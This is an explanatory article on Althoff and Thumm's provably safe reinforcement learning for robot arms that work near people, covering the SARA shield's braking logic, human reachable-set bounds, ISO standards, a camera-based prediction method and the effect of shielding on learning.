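# Matthias Althoff and Jakob Thumm on provably safe reinforcement learning for robots working near people

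## What do Althoff and Thumm guarantee, and how does their safety shield work?

In provably safe reinforcement learning, a controller learns a task by trial and error, and a second piece of software is mathematically proven to keep that controller from breaking a stated safety condition. The proof holds only under a list of assumptions. Matthias Althoff, professor of cyber-physical systems at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and Jakob Thumm, his former doctoral student, apply this method to robot arms that share a workspace with people. Their software, which they call a shield, computes everywhere a person could get to before the robot can stop. If the arm could still be moving in one of those places, the shield overrides the learned controller and brakes.

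Thumm joined Althoff's group in 2021, finished his doctorate in 2025 and then moved to Stanford as a postdoctoral scholar, according to his staff pages at TUM (*Jakob Thumm*) and Stanford ASL (*Jakob Thumm*). The braking logic in the shield is older than their collaboration. *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory* (Beckert, Pereira and Althoff, 2017) described a planner that checks each small piece of a robot's motion before the robot carries it out. *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2019) used the same scheme for arms that a user assembles from modules. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) added a learning controller, which neither earlier robot had. *A General Safety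 Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) then extended the system to permitted contact and named it SARA shield.

In their 2022 paper, Thumm and Althoff write that using ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) where people work is "irresponsible" without safety assurances, and that around humans "a very low chance of collision is still unacceptable". They object to two common remedies. Punishing collisions in the reward leaves the controller trading safety against speed, and training under constraints can make violations very rare but cannot rule them out.

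The first half of that position is hard to dispute for a fast industrial arm. The second half is stricter than industrial practice, which works by risk assessment and permits some contact. It is also stricter than any proof can guarantee, since the chance of a collision is zero only while the proof's assumptions hold. The shield moves the remaining risk from the untested behavior of a neural network to a few assumptions that an engineer can examine, such as how fast people move and how accurately the sensors locate them.

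### Learning controllers and reachable sets

In RL, a learned controller, called the agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. In the 2022 experiments, the agent observes the arm's joint angles and speeds, the target posture, the gripper's position, and the positions of the person's wrists and head relative to the gripper. The reward is −1 at every step until the arm reaches the target and 0 when it arrives, so arriving sooner gives a higher total.

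Thumm and Althoff trained their agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises the expected sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H measures how random the agent's choices are and α (here 0.2) sets how much that randomness counts. The algorithm rewards unpredictability so that the agent keeps exploring, and for the first 5,000 steps the actions are purely random. Nothing in this training limits what the agent might try, so the guarantee has to come from the shield, which treats every action as a proposal. The shield therefore works with any agent that learns while acting, however good or bad.

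The shield relies on reachable sets. A system's state x changes according to an equation ẋ = f(x, u, w), where u is an input and w a disturbance, each limited to a known range. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system could be in at that time, given the permitted starting points, inputs and disturbances. For a person, u stands for whatever the muscles might do. Nobody can compute this set exactly for such systems in general, so Althoff's group computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. Suppose a sensor locates a hand to within 1 cm and the hand cannot move faster than 2 m/s. After a tenth of a second, the hand must be inside a ball of radius 21 cm. The ball includes points the hand cannot reach because of the elbow, but this error can only cause a needless stop. A body's reachable occupancy is the set of points in space it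 could fill during a time interval. The shield's only test is whether the over-approximated occupancies of the person and the robot overlap. If they do not, the two cannot touch during that interval.

### The two ISO modes

The stopping rule comes from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Thumm and colleagues describe two relevant modes in the standard. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a human can reach it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may still be moving at contact, provided the force, pressure or energy stays below set limits. Factories usually implement the first mode with a light curtain around the workspace, which stops the robot when someone crosses it. The 2022 shield implements the same mode by recomputing the necessary separation many times a second.

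The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), keeps both names and lists them, together with hand-guided control, as "capabilities for collaborative applications". Speed and separation monitoring is clause 5.10.3, the same number Thumm and Althoff cited from a 2021 draft. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers complete installations, puts the separation distance in a normative (binding) annex and the contact limits in an informative annex, which is guidance. ISO has also incorporated most of a separate 2016 specification on collaborative robots and dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative.

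That last change affects what Thumm and Althoff can claim for the shield. Their 2022 abstract uses the phrase "ISO-verified human safety", meaning that the shield verifies ISO's stopping criterion. An installation also includes a gripper, a workpiece and sensors, and ISO has separate requirements for detecting faults in safety functions. A proof about the arm's motion would be one part of the safety case for the installation. Both parts of the standard also apply only to workplaces with adult workers, so they do not cover a robot in a home or a shop.

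### One cycle of the shield

The system runs at two rates. Every 200 ms the agent outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one per joint. The software multiplies each by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) and adds the result to the joint's current angle, which gives a goal posture. The multiplier is 0.4 radians because a joint turns that far in 200 ms at its top speed of 2 radians per second, so the arm does not reach its goal and stop before the next one comes. If a goal posture would hit the table, the software draws random replacements until one is clear of the table, and only then does the shield run its human-safety check.

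The shield runs every 4 ms, fifty times per action. It starts with an intended trajectory, the motion from the current state to the goal, within limits that avoid straining the joints. It takes one 4 ms step of that motion and appends a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the robot to a full stop. Together, these form the monitored trajectory, which the shield accepts or rejects as a whole.

When braking, a joint can use up to 10 rad/s² of acceleration instead of the usual 2, and up to 400 rad/s³ of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) instead of 15. This lets a joint at top speed stop in about 0.23 seconds, during which a person moving at 2 m/s covers less than half a metre. With the ordinary limits, stopping would take about 1.1 seconds, and the person would have to stay more than two metres away. A slow-moving arm stops even sooner, so shields of this kind can let a robot keep working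 with a person about 20 cm away, as Thumm and colleagues report.

The failsafe trajectory follows the same path as the intended one and changes only the speed along it. Beckert and colleagues formulated this by writing the path as a function ξ(s) of a parameter s. At full speed, s advances at the same rate as time (ṡ = 1). The planner brings ṡ smoothly down to 0 to brake and back up to 1 to recover. By the chain rule, a joint's acceleration is ξ″ṡ² + ξ′s̈, so the planner can limit s̈ in advance to keep every joint within its own limit. Althoff and colleagues also expect people to find braking along the path more predictable. A later paper by Thumm, Althoff and others, which Stanford ASL lists as submitted for 2026, applies this braking to controllers trained on demonstrations, because swerving would put the robot in situations that its training never covered.

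Next, the shield computes where the arm will be. It encloses each link in a capsule, a cylinder with half-spheres at both ends, and then builds a larger capsule around the link's whole movement. The ends of a link travel along curves, so the larger capsule needs a margin. Beckert and colleagues proved that if the second derivative of a point's position along the path never exceeds α, the point strays from the straight line between its start and end by at most αs²/8, where s is the length of the stretch in the path parameter. At 2 m/s² over a fifth of a second, this margin is 1 cm. For each end of the link, the software puts a ball around the start and end positions and enlarges it by the link's radius and the margin. It then encloses the two balls in one capsule. Because a capsule is convex, it also contains everything between the two ends.

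The shield also encloses the person in capsules, which grow with time to cover every movement the assumptions allow. Checking two capsules for overlap takes little computation, because the program only has to find the shortest distance between their centre lines and compare it with the sum of the radii. Thumm and colleagues require that, in every time interval until the robot stands still, the reachable occupancy of each robot link has no point in common with that of any body part. Checking each interval separately allows trajectories in which a person's hand could reach a spot after the robot's arm has left it. A single overlap within any interval is enough to reject the entire monitored trajectory.

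If the check passes, the robot takes the single step of its intended trajectory. If it fails, the robot follows the failsafe trajectory from the last monitored trajectory that passed. Either way, the shield starts again 4 ms later.

Suppose a person reaches across the table while the arm is moving towards a goal. The next check fails and the arm begins to brake. While it brakes, the shield keeps planning ways to speed up again. When the person withdraws their hand, one of these plans passes and the arm accelerates from its current speed. If the agent then issues a new goal and the first motion towards it fails the check, the arm brakes along its old path. A step later, a motion from the arm's new position passes and the arm switches to it. In Beckert's recordings from a real arm, the check switched rapidly between safe and unsafe when somebody stood close. The arm still moved smoothly because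 the planner keeps accelerations continuous, and it settled at a speed low enough to keep its occupancy and the person's apart.

### The proof, and the premises it uses

A passed check guarantees safety for only a fraction of a second. Althoff's group uses induction to remove this time limit. They prove that the robot has a verified way to stop at the start of the first step, and that if it has one at the start of any step, it will also have one at the start of the next.

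In the first case, the robot starts at rest. The shield plans one step and a failsafe trajectory after it, and the robot may move only if the two together pass the check. Otherwise, it stays where it is. This part of the proof assumes that the robot is stationary at the start and treats a stationary robot as safe by definition.

Suppose that at some later step the robot has a verified failsafe trajectory starting at that moment. The shield has meanwhile checked a new monitored trajectory. If it passed, the robot takes one step and then has the new failsafe trajectory. If it failed, the robot follows the failsafe trajectory it already had, and after one step the rest of that trajectory is still a verified way to stop. In both cases the robot again has a verified failsafe trajectory 4 ms later, so it has one at every step after that.

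When a new check fails, the robot relies on an earlier one, even though the person has moved since. The earlier check still holds because it covered everything the person could do before the robot stopped. The proof therefore assumes that no body part moves faster than a set limit (2 m/s in the 2022 paper) and that the sensors locate the person within a known error. If someone moves faster than the limit, the earlier check no longer guarantees safety.

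The safety guarantee doesn't require every check to finish on time, because Althoff and colleagues make braking the default. A check takes 0.5 ms on average on a laptop, well within the 4 ms available, but some checks could take longer. A new plan replaces the stored one only if the check finishes in time. If the planning computer fails completely, the robot follows the failsafe trajectory already in its memory, provided the motors and their controllers still work.

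The guarantee also depends on how closely the robot follows its planned motion. The capsules enclose the motion that the planner computed, but the actual arm always lags or overshoots a little. In 2022 Thumm and Althoff assumed that the arm follows its trajectory exactly. They referred readers who wanted to account for deviations to an earlier method, from Pereira and Althoff, in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets* (2015). Read literally, the 2022 guarantee is about an ideal arm, and the experiments in that paper were all simulations. The 2024 paper instead assumes a bounded tracking error, which enters the computation as a disturbance and makes the robot's occupancy larger. This assumption is much more reasonable for a real robot, but someone must still establish the bound for each arm and controller. Thumm and colleagues used a standard feedback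 controller in their own experiments and cited previous work for a different one whose error bounds had been demonstrated.

### Why frequent checks leave the robot more freedom

A shield that can intervene every 4 ms disrupts the robot less than one that checks each action only once. If the shield checked only when the agent acts, it would have to verify as safe the full 200 ms of motion plus the braking time, 0.43 seconds in all for an arm at top speed. A person moving at 2 m/s could come 85 cm closer in that time. With a check every 4 ms, the shield has to verify only one short step plus the braking time, during which the person could come about 46 cm closer. The robot can also resume 4 ms after a refusal instead of waiting for the next action.

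Many other provably safe methods have a similar drawback because they restrict the agent's choice beforehand. An earlier system from Althoff's group for lane changes on motorways removed every unsafe action from a short list. Others replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which requires a formula for the safe region, and that formula is difficult to write when the obstacle is a person. Thumm and Althoff let the agent pick any goal for the robot's joints, including one that a person is currently blocking, and their shield checks during the motion whether the way has cleared.

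According to the later paper, the 2022 paper demonstrated that a faster shield is less restrictive. But the 2022 experiments compare an agent that has the shield with one that does not, without varying the shield's rate. The geometric argument is enough to support the claim without them. It also shows that increasing the rate soon brings little further benefit, because braking time dominates. Checking every millisecond would gain the robot another 6 mm.

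A user study in the *Science Robotics* paper tested how such a scheme affects efficiency in practice. Thirty people fetched jigsaw pieces from the workspace of a moving arm. For some, the arm ran the online check, and for the others it stopped whenever a person entered a fixed zone. The online check cut the robot's idle time by 36 percent and made no difference to how fast people finished. TUM's 2019 press release, *Safe, low-cost, modular, self-programming robots*, reported this as robots needing 36 percent less time for their tasks, which the study did not measure. The arm repeated preset movements, so the study did not test the check on a robot that learns.

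### "Safe" means stopped

Beckert and colleagues state the condition exactly: at every moment, either the robot's occupancy and the person's do not intersect, or the robot's joint velocities are zero. The guarantee therefore allows contact while the robot is stationary. Althoff and colleagues say they exclude collisions "except when the robot is at rest", and Thumm and Althoff count it as a "safe collision" when their simulated human walks into the stationary arm, which happened in roughly a tenth of the episodes in one experiment.

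This definition is sensible for a smooth arm at table height, and no controller could promise more, because a person can always walk into a parked machine. It is less reassuring if the gripper holds a blade, because the shield would stop the blade in time but a person could still walk into it. Preventing that injury would depend on the shape of the tool, which ISO covers in its requirements for grippers and other end-effectors. The condition also does not require the robot to finish its task, so an arm that stays frozen for as long as somebody stands next to it still satisfies the condition.

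## How can a program bound where a person could move next?

In *Overapproximative Arm Occupancy Prediction for Human-Robot Co-existence Built from Archetypal Movements* (2016), Pereira and Althoff base the safety check on what a human arm can physically do, whatever the person intends. Most research on human motion instead tries to forecast the most likely next movement. Pereira and Althoff argue that such forecasts cannot support a safety guarantee, because they may not account for a reflex. They use forecasts only to plan the robot's long-range route, where a wrong guess wastes a little time.

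### Measuring the fastest arm movements

Pereira and Althoff recorded 38 people, 12 women and 26 men, aged 18 to 49 with a median age of 24. Half did at least three hours of sport a week. Each person punched forward and swept an arm across its range as fast as possible, while six infrared cameras tracked markers on the arm 120 times a second. They used the recordings to find the extreme positions, speeds and accelerations of each joint in a simplified model of the arm.

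A common arm model has four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move): three rotations at the shoulder and one at the elbow. It fails when the arm is straight. Turning the upper arm about its own axis then hardly moves the forearm, so tiny measurement errors look like enormous accelerations. The 2016 paper therefore reduces the model to three degrees of freedom by replacing that rotation and the elbow with a single sliding joint, which moves a sphere enclosing the forearm towards or away from the shoulder.

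The prediction itself is short. If a joint starts at angle q₀ with velocity v₀, then after time t its angle must lie in all three of these intervals:

- [q_min, q_max], the joint's range
- q₀ + [v_min, v_max]·t, from the speed limits
- q₀ + v₀t + [a_min, a_max]·t²/2, from the acceleration limits

The program widens q₀ and v₀ by the sensor error, finds where the intervals overlap, and converts the overlap into a region of space. A sphere around the wrist covers every position the hand could take. Its radius is 20.5 cm, the 95th-percentile hand length for British men.

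In *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* (2018), Pereira and Althoff applied the method to both arm models and added a tighter acceleration limit. An elbow near the end of its range can only accelerate away from that end, so the possible accelerations depend on the arm's current state. They described this dependence with a linear formula and used linear programming to find the narrowest band that contained every recorded data point.

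To test the prediction, they took recordings from a public database at Carnegie Mellon University and checked whether every marker on the arm stayed inside the predicted region. For comparison, they tested a region that simply grows at 1.6 m/s, a speed from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a machine to place its safeguards. The 2016 results, for predictions up to 33 ms ahead, were:

| Type of movement | Recordings | Inside the region from measured limits | Inside the 1.6 m/s region |
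|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday (including construction work and stumbling) | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| Sport | 67 | 67 | 44 |
| Dance | 58 | 58 | 19 |
| Acrobatics | 68 | 60 | 17 |

In the 2018 tests of predictions up to 50 ms ahead, all everyday movements again stayed inside the predicted region, but a few of the others left it. When Pereira and Althoff halved the speed and acceleration limits, some everyday movements left it too. They conclude that the limits are not excessive, although a smaller cut might still have kept all everyday movements inside.

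The size of the region was more of a problem than computation time, which was less than 1 ms for the 2016 version and less than 5 ms on average for the 2018 version. In 2016 the region filled 0.28 m³ after 17 ms, 0.54 m³ after 33 ms and around 1.5 m³ after 50 ms. Pereira and Althoff estimate that an arm can reach about 1.6 m³ in total, so a prediction 50 ms ahead barely narrowed down where the arm could be, and a robot arm at full speed needs several times that long to stop.

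Pereira and Althoff point out that workshop rules typically forbid the acrobatics, and they would leave the choice of movements to legislators and standards committees. This seems right. Even though the maximum speed of the 38 volunteers was measured, deciding which movements a robot must allow for is a policy choice, and the guarantee covers only the movements chosen.

### Could a faster arm escape?

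The volunteers' peak elbow accelerations were 676 rad/s² when bending the arm and −524 rad/s² when straightening it. An earlier camera study by Amis and colleagues found average peaks of 780 and −800 rad/s², with individual movements reaching up to 1,200 rad/s² and causing pain. Pereira and Althoff say the figures agree well, and they use the comparison to justify the filter they used to remove noise from their data.

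A safety bound must not be too low, though, and the average peak in the earlier study was above their highest value, by 15 percent for bending and 53 percent for straightening. The set-up may explain part of this gap, because the earlier subjects rested their arms on a flat surface. If an elbow kept up the extra 276 rad/s² for 33 ms, it would turn a further 9 degrees and move the wrist about 5 cm. The generous shapes around the forearm and hand are probably large enough to cover an error of that size, but the shield is supposed to guarantee safety.

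Stark, Pereira and Althoff, in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Human Arms with a Biomechanical Model* (2018), used a detailed computer model of an arm with 50 muscles, rather than volunteers, to search for muscle signals that would move the arm outside the predicted region. Even if each muscle is either fully on or fully off, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. They sorted the muscles into ten groups with similar effects, which left 1,024 combinations, and simulated all of them from each starting position. They then used a random search, branching out from the results, to find movements in which the signals change partway.

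At 33 and 50 ms, the only escapes they found were anatomically impossible. In one, the elbow bent to more than 175 degrees, whereas healthy men can bend theirs only to 146. The arm model has no flesh to stop its forearm from folding into its upper arm.

This is good evidence that the simplified joints do not leave out any major movement. However, the search could have missed a rarer movement that leaves the predicted region, and Stark and colleagues checked only where each movement ended, not the points it passed through. They also tested the joint-based prediction with limits measured from volunteers, which the later shield does not use.

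### From joint angles to capsules

Working out joint angles from sensor data takes time, and the resulting regions have complicated shapes. Pereira and Althoff, in *A Cartesian-Space Method for Calculating Human Reachable Occupancy* (2017), dropped the joints and applied the same three kinds of limit directly to points in space. Take a wrist at position y with velocity v, measured to within δ and δ′:

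- By the acceleration limit a, it stays in a ball around y + vt with radius δ + δ′t + at²/2.
- By the speed limit V, it stays in a ball around y with radius δ + Vt.
- By the length of the arm, it stays within full reach of the shoulder, which may itself be moving.

Capsules around the balls for shoulder, elbow and wrist then enclose the whole arm. Each calculation took about 0.2 ms, compared with 0.46 ms for the joint-based method. All three regions contained the arm in all 90 recordings that resembled work at a station. The acceleration region failed to contain it in one of 32 basketball recordings and four of 13 from other sports.

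In *SaRA* (2022), Schepp, Thumm and colleagues extended this to the whole body, using capsules or balls for 14 body parts, and rewrote it in C++. Computing all three regions and comparing them with the robot's took 22 microseconds on average and 98 at worst. A robot controller typically issues a command every 500 to 4,000 microseconds, so the program could check several people in each cycle. In trials with a real arm, a person approached slowly, threw punches, attempted a headbutt and set down a box. The robot stopped before every potential collision, and the person's markers never left any of the regions.

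SaRA accepts a robot motion if any one of the three regions is clear of the robot. If every region contains the person, one clear region is enough to prove the motion safe. But because SaRA needs only one clear region, a single limit set too low can cause SaRA to accept an unsafe motion.

SaRA assumes that people stay within fixed limits, rather than within the fastest movements measured in volunteers, and its limits are much lower than what the volunteers achieved. Schepp and colleagues took them from the 2019 *Science Robotics* paper, using 2 m/s for every tracked body part and 50 m/s² for arms and hands. In the 2017 report, the region based on measured speeds filled 8 m³ after 67 ms. At 2 m/s, a hand moves 13 cm in that time, and the region would fill less than half a cubic metre. An elbow acceleration of 676 rad/s² means roughly 200 m/s² at a wrist 30 cm away, which is four times SaRA's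 limit.

The practical reason for the change is that it lets a robot work much closer to people. With the measured limits, a robot that takes a fifth of a second to stop could hardly move at full speed within arm's reach of anyone. With the lower limits, however, the guarantee no longer covers a fast punch or flinch.

### What the 2 m/s limit is based on

The papers cite two speeds from ISO 13855. In their arm studies, Pereira and Althoff used 1.6 m/s, which they described as the maximum for the upper body of somebody who is not walking. Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s, as do the later papers. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by the safety equipment maker Pilz, the standard sets 2 m/s for reaching with the upper limbs and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the calculation with 2 m/s gives a separation of more than half a metre, the designer may recalculate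 with 1.6 m/s, but the separation may not go below half a metre. The 2 m/s figure is therefore the appropriate one for a hand, and also the more cautious.

The papers cite the 2010 edition, which ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced. According to Pilz, the new edition keeps both speeds. It describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and notes that some approaches can be faster. It applies to people aged 14 and over and, like ISO (2010), leaves out running, jumping and falling, so its figures don't cover a worker who trips and falls towards the robot.

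Engineers use these speeds to decide where to put a light curtain. The shield applies 2 m/s more strictly, as the maximum speed of every body part at every instant. Three of the 96 everyday recordings exceeded a similar limit of 1.6 m/s within 33 ms. Fewer would exceed 2 m/s, but the volunteers' punches certainly did.

A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 m in the 0.225 s that a robot joint turning at 2 rad/s needs to stop. This estimate uses the braking limits of Thumm and Althoff's robot, but the calculation is not theirs. Braking takes 10/400 = 0.025 s to reach full strength and another 0.025 s to fade out, and each of these phases slows the joint by 0.125 rad/s. Full braking removes the remaining 1.75 rad/s in 0.175 s.

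That distance does not include any allowance for sensing. With the values Schepp and colleagues assumed for their motion-capture system, a 10 ms delay adds 2 cm and the position error adds another 4 mm. A hand moving at 4 m/s would cover 90 cm while the robot braked, twice the distance the shield allowed for. The acceleration limit doesn't help over such a long interval, because for a hand that starts at rest, a limit of 50 m/s² gives a smaller region than a limit of 2 m/s only for the first 80 ms. When the robot is moving fast, the distance it keeps from a hand therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed limit on hand speed.

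### Replacing markers with cameras

SaRA accepts joint positions from any sensor with a known error bound. The 4 mm figure is for a system in which the person wears reflective markers. In *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated training tasks that includes the shield, the simulator supplies positions and velocities directly, so its experiments do not test sensing. Factory workers would not normally wear markers, and cameras cannot see a hand behind a box. Schepp and colleagues left hidden body parts to future work.

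In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) use ordinary cameras and drop the assumption that a person might move at top speed in any direction. A neural network finds the person's joints in two camera images, and the program combines these into 3D positions. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to predict the next 10 (0.4 seconds). Both networks also estimate the uncertainty of their outputs.

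A network's estimate of its own uncertainty carries no guarantee, so the researchers calibrate it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any predictor's output into regions with a chosen probability of containing the true value. On recordings not used in training, they divide each prediction error by the network's uncertainty estimate √λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the predicted covariance matrix. They sort the n resulting scores and set α to the score at rank (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. The program then draws a ball of radius α√λ around each new prediction. With ε set to 0.01 percent, each ball contains its joint with a probability of at least 99.99 percent.

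That holds only if new situations are exchangeable with the calibration recordings, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The program therefore scores every input for unfamiliarity. If a camera image scores too high, the program discards the pose and substitutes its earlier prediction, and it accepts new predictions only when the last three poses came from real images. Compared with requiring 50 good images in a row, this cut invalid pose histories by 24 percent and raised the average position error by 1.9 percent. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration does not cover the substituted predictions. They tested the detector on pictures of tigers and on movements with the frames shuffled, and it flagged nearly all of these as unfamiliar, though a worker in a bulky coat would be harder to flag.

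The regions are much smaller than those that grow at 2 m/s, with a median volume of 0.090 m³ compared with 0.686 m³. However, a joint was outside its region in 1.6 of every 10,000 cases. This is above the target of 1 in 10,000 and about 30 times the rate for the 2 m/s regions.

Whether this is safe enough depends on how often a failed prediction leads to contact. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades them from a to e by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Collaborative robots are usually designed to meet level d, which requires a probability below 10⁻⁶. Thumm and colleagues count a dangerous failure when the shield approves a motion and the robot touches the person. They bound the hourly rate by multiplying three numbers: 900,000 checks per hour, the probability that a prediction fails, and the probability that a failed prediction leads to contact.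 In the test recordings, 1.3 percent of predictions failed, meaning that at least one joint left its ball at some point. The researchers replayed these failures 265 billion times with the person at random places within 10 m of a simulated robot, and four replays ended in contact. After allowing for sampling error, they put the rate at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999 percent confidence, or one failure in about 120 years of continuous operation.

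The confidence figure covers only chance variation within this simulation, and several features of the simulation make the result look better. The simulated person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If failures rise in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes per hour would raise the bound above 10⁻⁶, and the bound for somebody who works beside the robot all day would be far higher. All the test recordings show one person and the calibration recordings show one other, so replaying them can't show how much people differ.

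Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which a body part exceeded 2 m/s, to match the assumption behind the older method. That makes the comparison fair, but the test doesn't show how well the camera system would handle a sudden fast movement, the case that led Pereira and Althoff to reject forecasts. On the same test, the plain 2 m/s regions had a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, about six times lower than the camera system's. The camera system lets the robot work closer to people, but at a higher risk.

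Besides a low failure rate, the standard requires a suitable hardware design and protection against software faults for level d. Thumm and colleagues say their system has a single channel with no hardware redundancy. It assumes that exactly one person is present. Its median computing time is 66 ms, longer than the 40 ms between camera frames, and they have not yet established real-time guarantees. In trials on a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. Those trials used a single depth camera, but the failure rate comes from recordings made with a pair of ordinary cameras, so it does not apply to the robot in the trials.

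## Does a robot still learn its task with the shield in place?

A shield limits what the agent can try, and the robot often does something other than what the agent chose. Both could impair training. But the shield also prevents crashes, so the robot gets more practice out of each attempt. In experiments by Althoff's group, the shield hurt learning in some cases and helped in others, depending on the task and on how the shield handled unsafe actions.

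### Reaching past a person

Thumm and Althoff ran two simulated experiments with a six-joint arm mounted on a table. In each episode (one attempt at the task), a simulated person walks up to the table and turns a wrench. The person's movements come from a single motion-capture recording, with small random changes to its position and starting time. An episode ends when the arm reaches its goal posture, when the arm and the person touch, or after 100 actions, which take 20 seconds. Each agent trained for 6,000 episodes (200 epochs of 30).

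An arm that moves at random rarely reaches an exact posture, so Thumm and Althoff combined soft actor-critic with hindsight experience replay. After each episode, the program stores four extra copies of every step, replacing the goal in each copy with a posture the arm reached later in that episode. This lets the robot learn from a failed attempt as an example of how to reach a different goal.

In one experiment, the goals were random postures. The unshielded agent had a dangerous collision in about 20 percent of episodes, or roughly 1,200 over the whole training, while the shielded agent had none. Both finished with a success rate of about 65 percent, though the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. The shielded agent ran out of time in 25 percent of episodes, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal. Its other failures were contacts with the stationary arm.

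In the other experiment, the shortest path to the goal led through the person. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes during the second half. It never learned to reach the goal, while the shielded agent learned to move around the person.

Thumm and Althoff attribute this difference to the collisions, because each one ends the episode. An agent that always crashes halfway never explores the space beyond the person. Hindsight replay can't provide that experience, because it only uses postures the arm has reached. With the shield, the arm stops and the episode continues, so the agent eventually tries a way around the person.

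The reward may also have worked against the unshielded agent. The agent loses a point for every action, so it loses 10 points if it crashes after 10 actions but about 30 if it takes a successful detour of 30 actions. Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty for collisions. They say it didn't help, but they left out the results. The benefit of the shield might therefore be smaller with a different reward, or in a simulation that continues after a collision. The experiments also compare the shield only with no protection, so they don't show how it would perform against other safe RL methods. They use one recorded movement in simulation, which is weak evidence about other tasks or real robots.

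### Braking less often

Sudden braking is uncomfortable for people nearby and strains the robot, which then needs time to start moving again. One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried this in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated mobile robot that had to find the right button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else and did much worse at its task.

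They propose two methods that instead change a risky action before the robot begins it. Both first run an extra check on the entire action plus braking, not just one short step of it. If the robot could meet an obstacle at any point, the program looks for a different action.

Proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes the check. If none passes after a set number of draws, the robot carries out a neutral action, such as staying where it is. Proactive projection tries to stay close to what the agent wanted:

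1. The program enlarges each obstacle's reachable occupancy by the radius of the robot's capsule, so that it can treat that part of the robot as a line or a point.
2. It draws a straight line from the robot's current position to the place where the action would take it, and finds the farthest point the robot can reach before entering an enlarged region. If the robot is already inside one, it picks the nearest point outside instead.
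3. It plans a motion to the new target and checks it. If the check fails, it moves the target closer and tries again, and after a set number of failures it uses the neutral action.

The guarantee doesn't depend on either method, because the shield still checks every step. However, the robot loses some of the freedom that the shield's frequent checks give it.

Thumm and colleagues compared both methods with constrained RL, which penalizes each intervention and adjusts the penalty during training to keep total interventions below a limit. On four navigation tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tests, projection greatly reduced interventions, lowered the reward only slightly, and still earned more reward than constrained RL. Replacement helped less because the random draws often failed to produce an action that passed.

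On a reaching task with a simulated six-joint arm and a moving person, the shield alone intervened in 2.5 percent of actions, and in up to 7.5 percent early in training. Replacement and projection each lowered the 2.5 percent rate to about 0.25 percent. On this task, replacement did not reduce performance and projection reduced it slightly. Constrained RL failed to produce an agent that both did the task well and triggered the shield less often, even after an exhaustive search for better settings.

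The researchers then ran the trained agents on a real Schunk arm. They report that the shielded agent consistently completed the task, and that with replacement or projection the arm moved away from the person, moved more smoothly and needed fewer interventions. They describe these trials and provide a video but give no counts, so the tenfold reduction comes from simulation.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

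In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues reviewed 47 works and sorted them by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, and only those between −0.3 and 0.3 are safe.

- Action replacement swaps an unsafe number for a random safe one, or for the output of a failsafe controller.
- Action projection picks the nearest safe number, so 0.4 and 0.9 both become 0.3.
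- Action masking lets the agent choose only safe actions in the first place. In the version that Krasowski and colleagues devised for continuous actions, the program shrinks the whole range to fit, so 0.9 becomes 0.27 and 0.4 becomes 0.12.

Projection can cause a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Because 0.4 and 0.9 lead to the same movement, they earn the same reward, and the agent can't tell that 0.4 was nearly right. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction makes their rewards differ. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing harms learning more when the projection is built into the agent's own network than when it is part of the agent's environment. With suitable remedies, though, the built-in version can do as well or better.

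Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five RL algorithms, including two versions of PPO, and trained each combination ten times. Every shielded agent stayed safe. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection.

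The averages hide a large difference between algorithms. In test flights after training, the unshielded drones had a safety violation rate above 90 percent under three of the algorithms, with average rewards between −0.86 and −0.90 (closer to zero is better). With replacement or projection, the same three algorithms earned between −0.44 and −0.15. The version of PPO that picks from a fixed list of actions learned to fly safely without any help, so it is a better test of what a shield costs:

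| Treatment of unsafe actions | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a penalty for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.11 | – |
| Random safe replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Masking | −0.25 | – |
| Failsafe replacement | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Projection | −0.34 | −0.24 |

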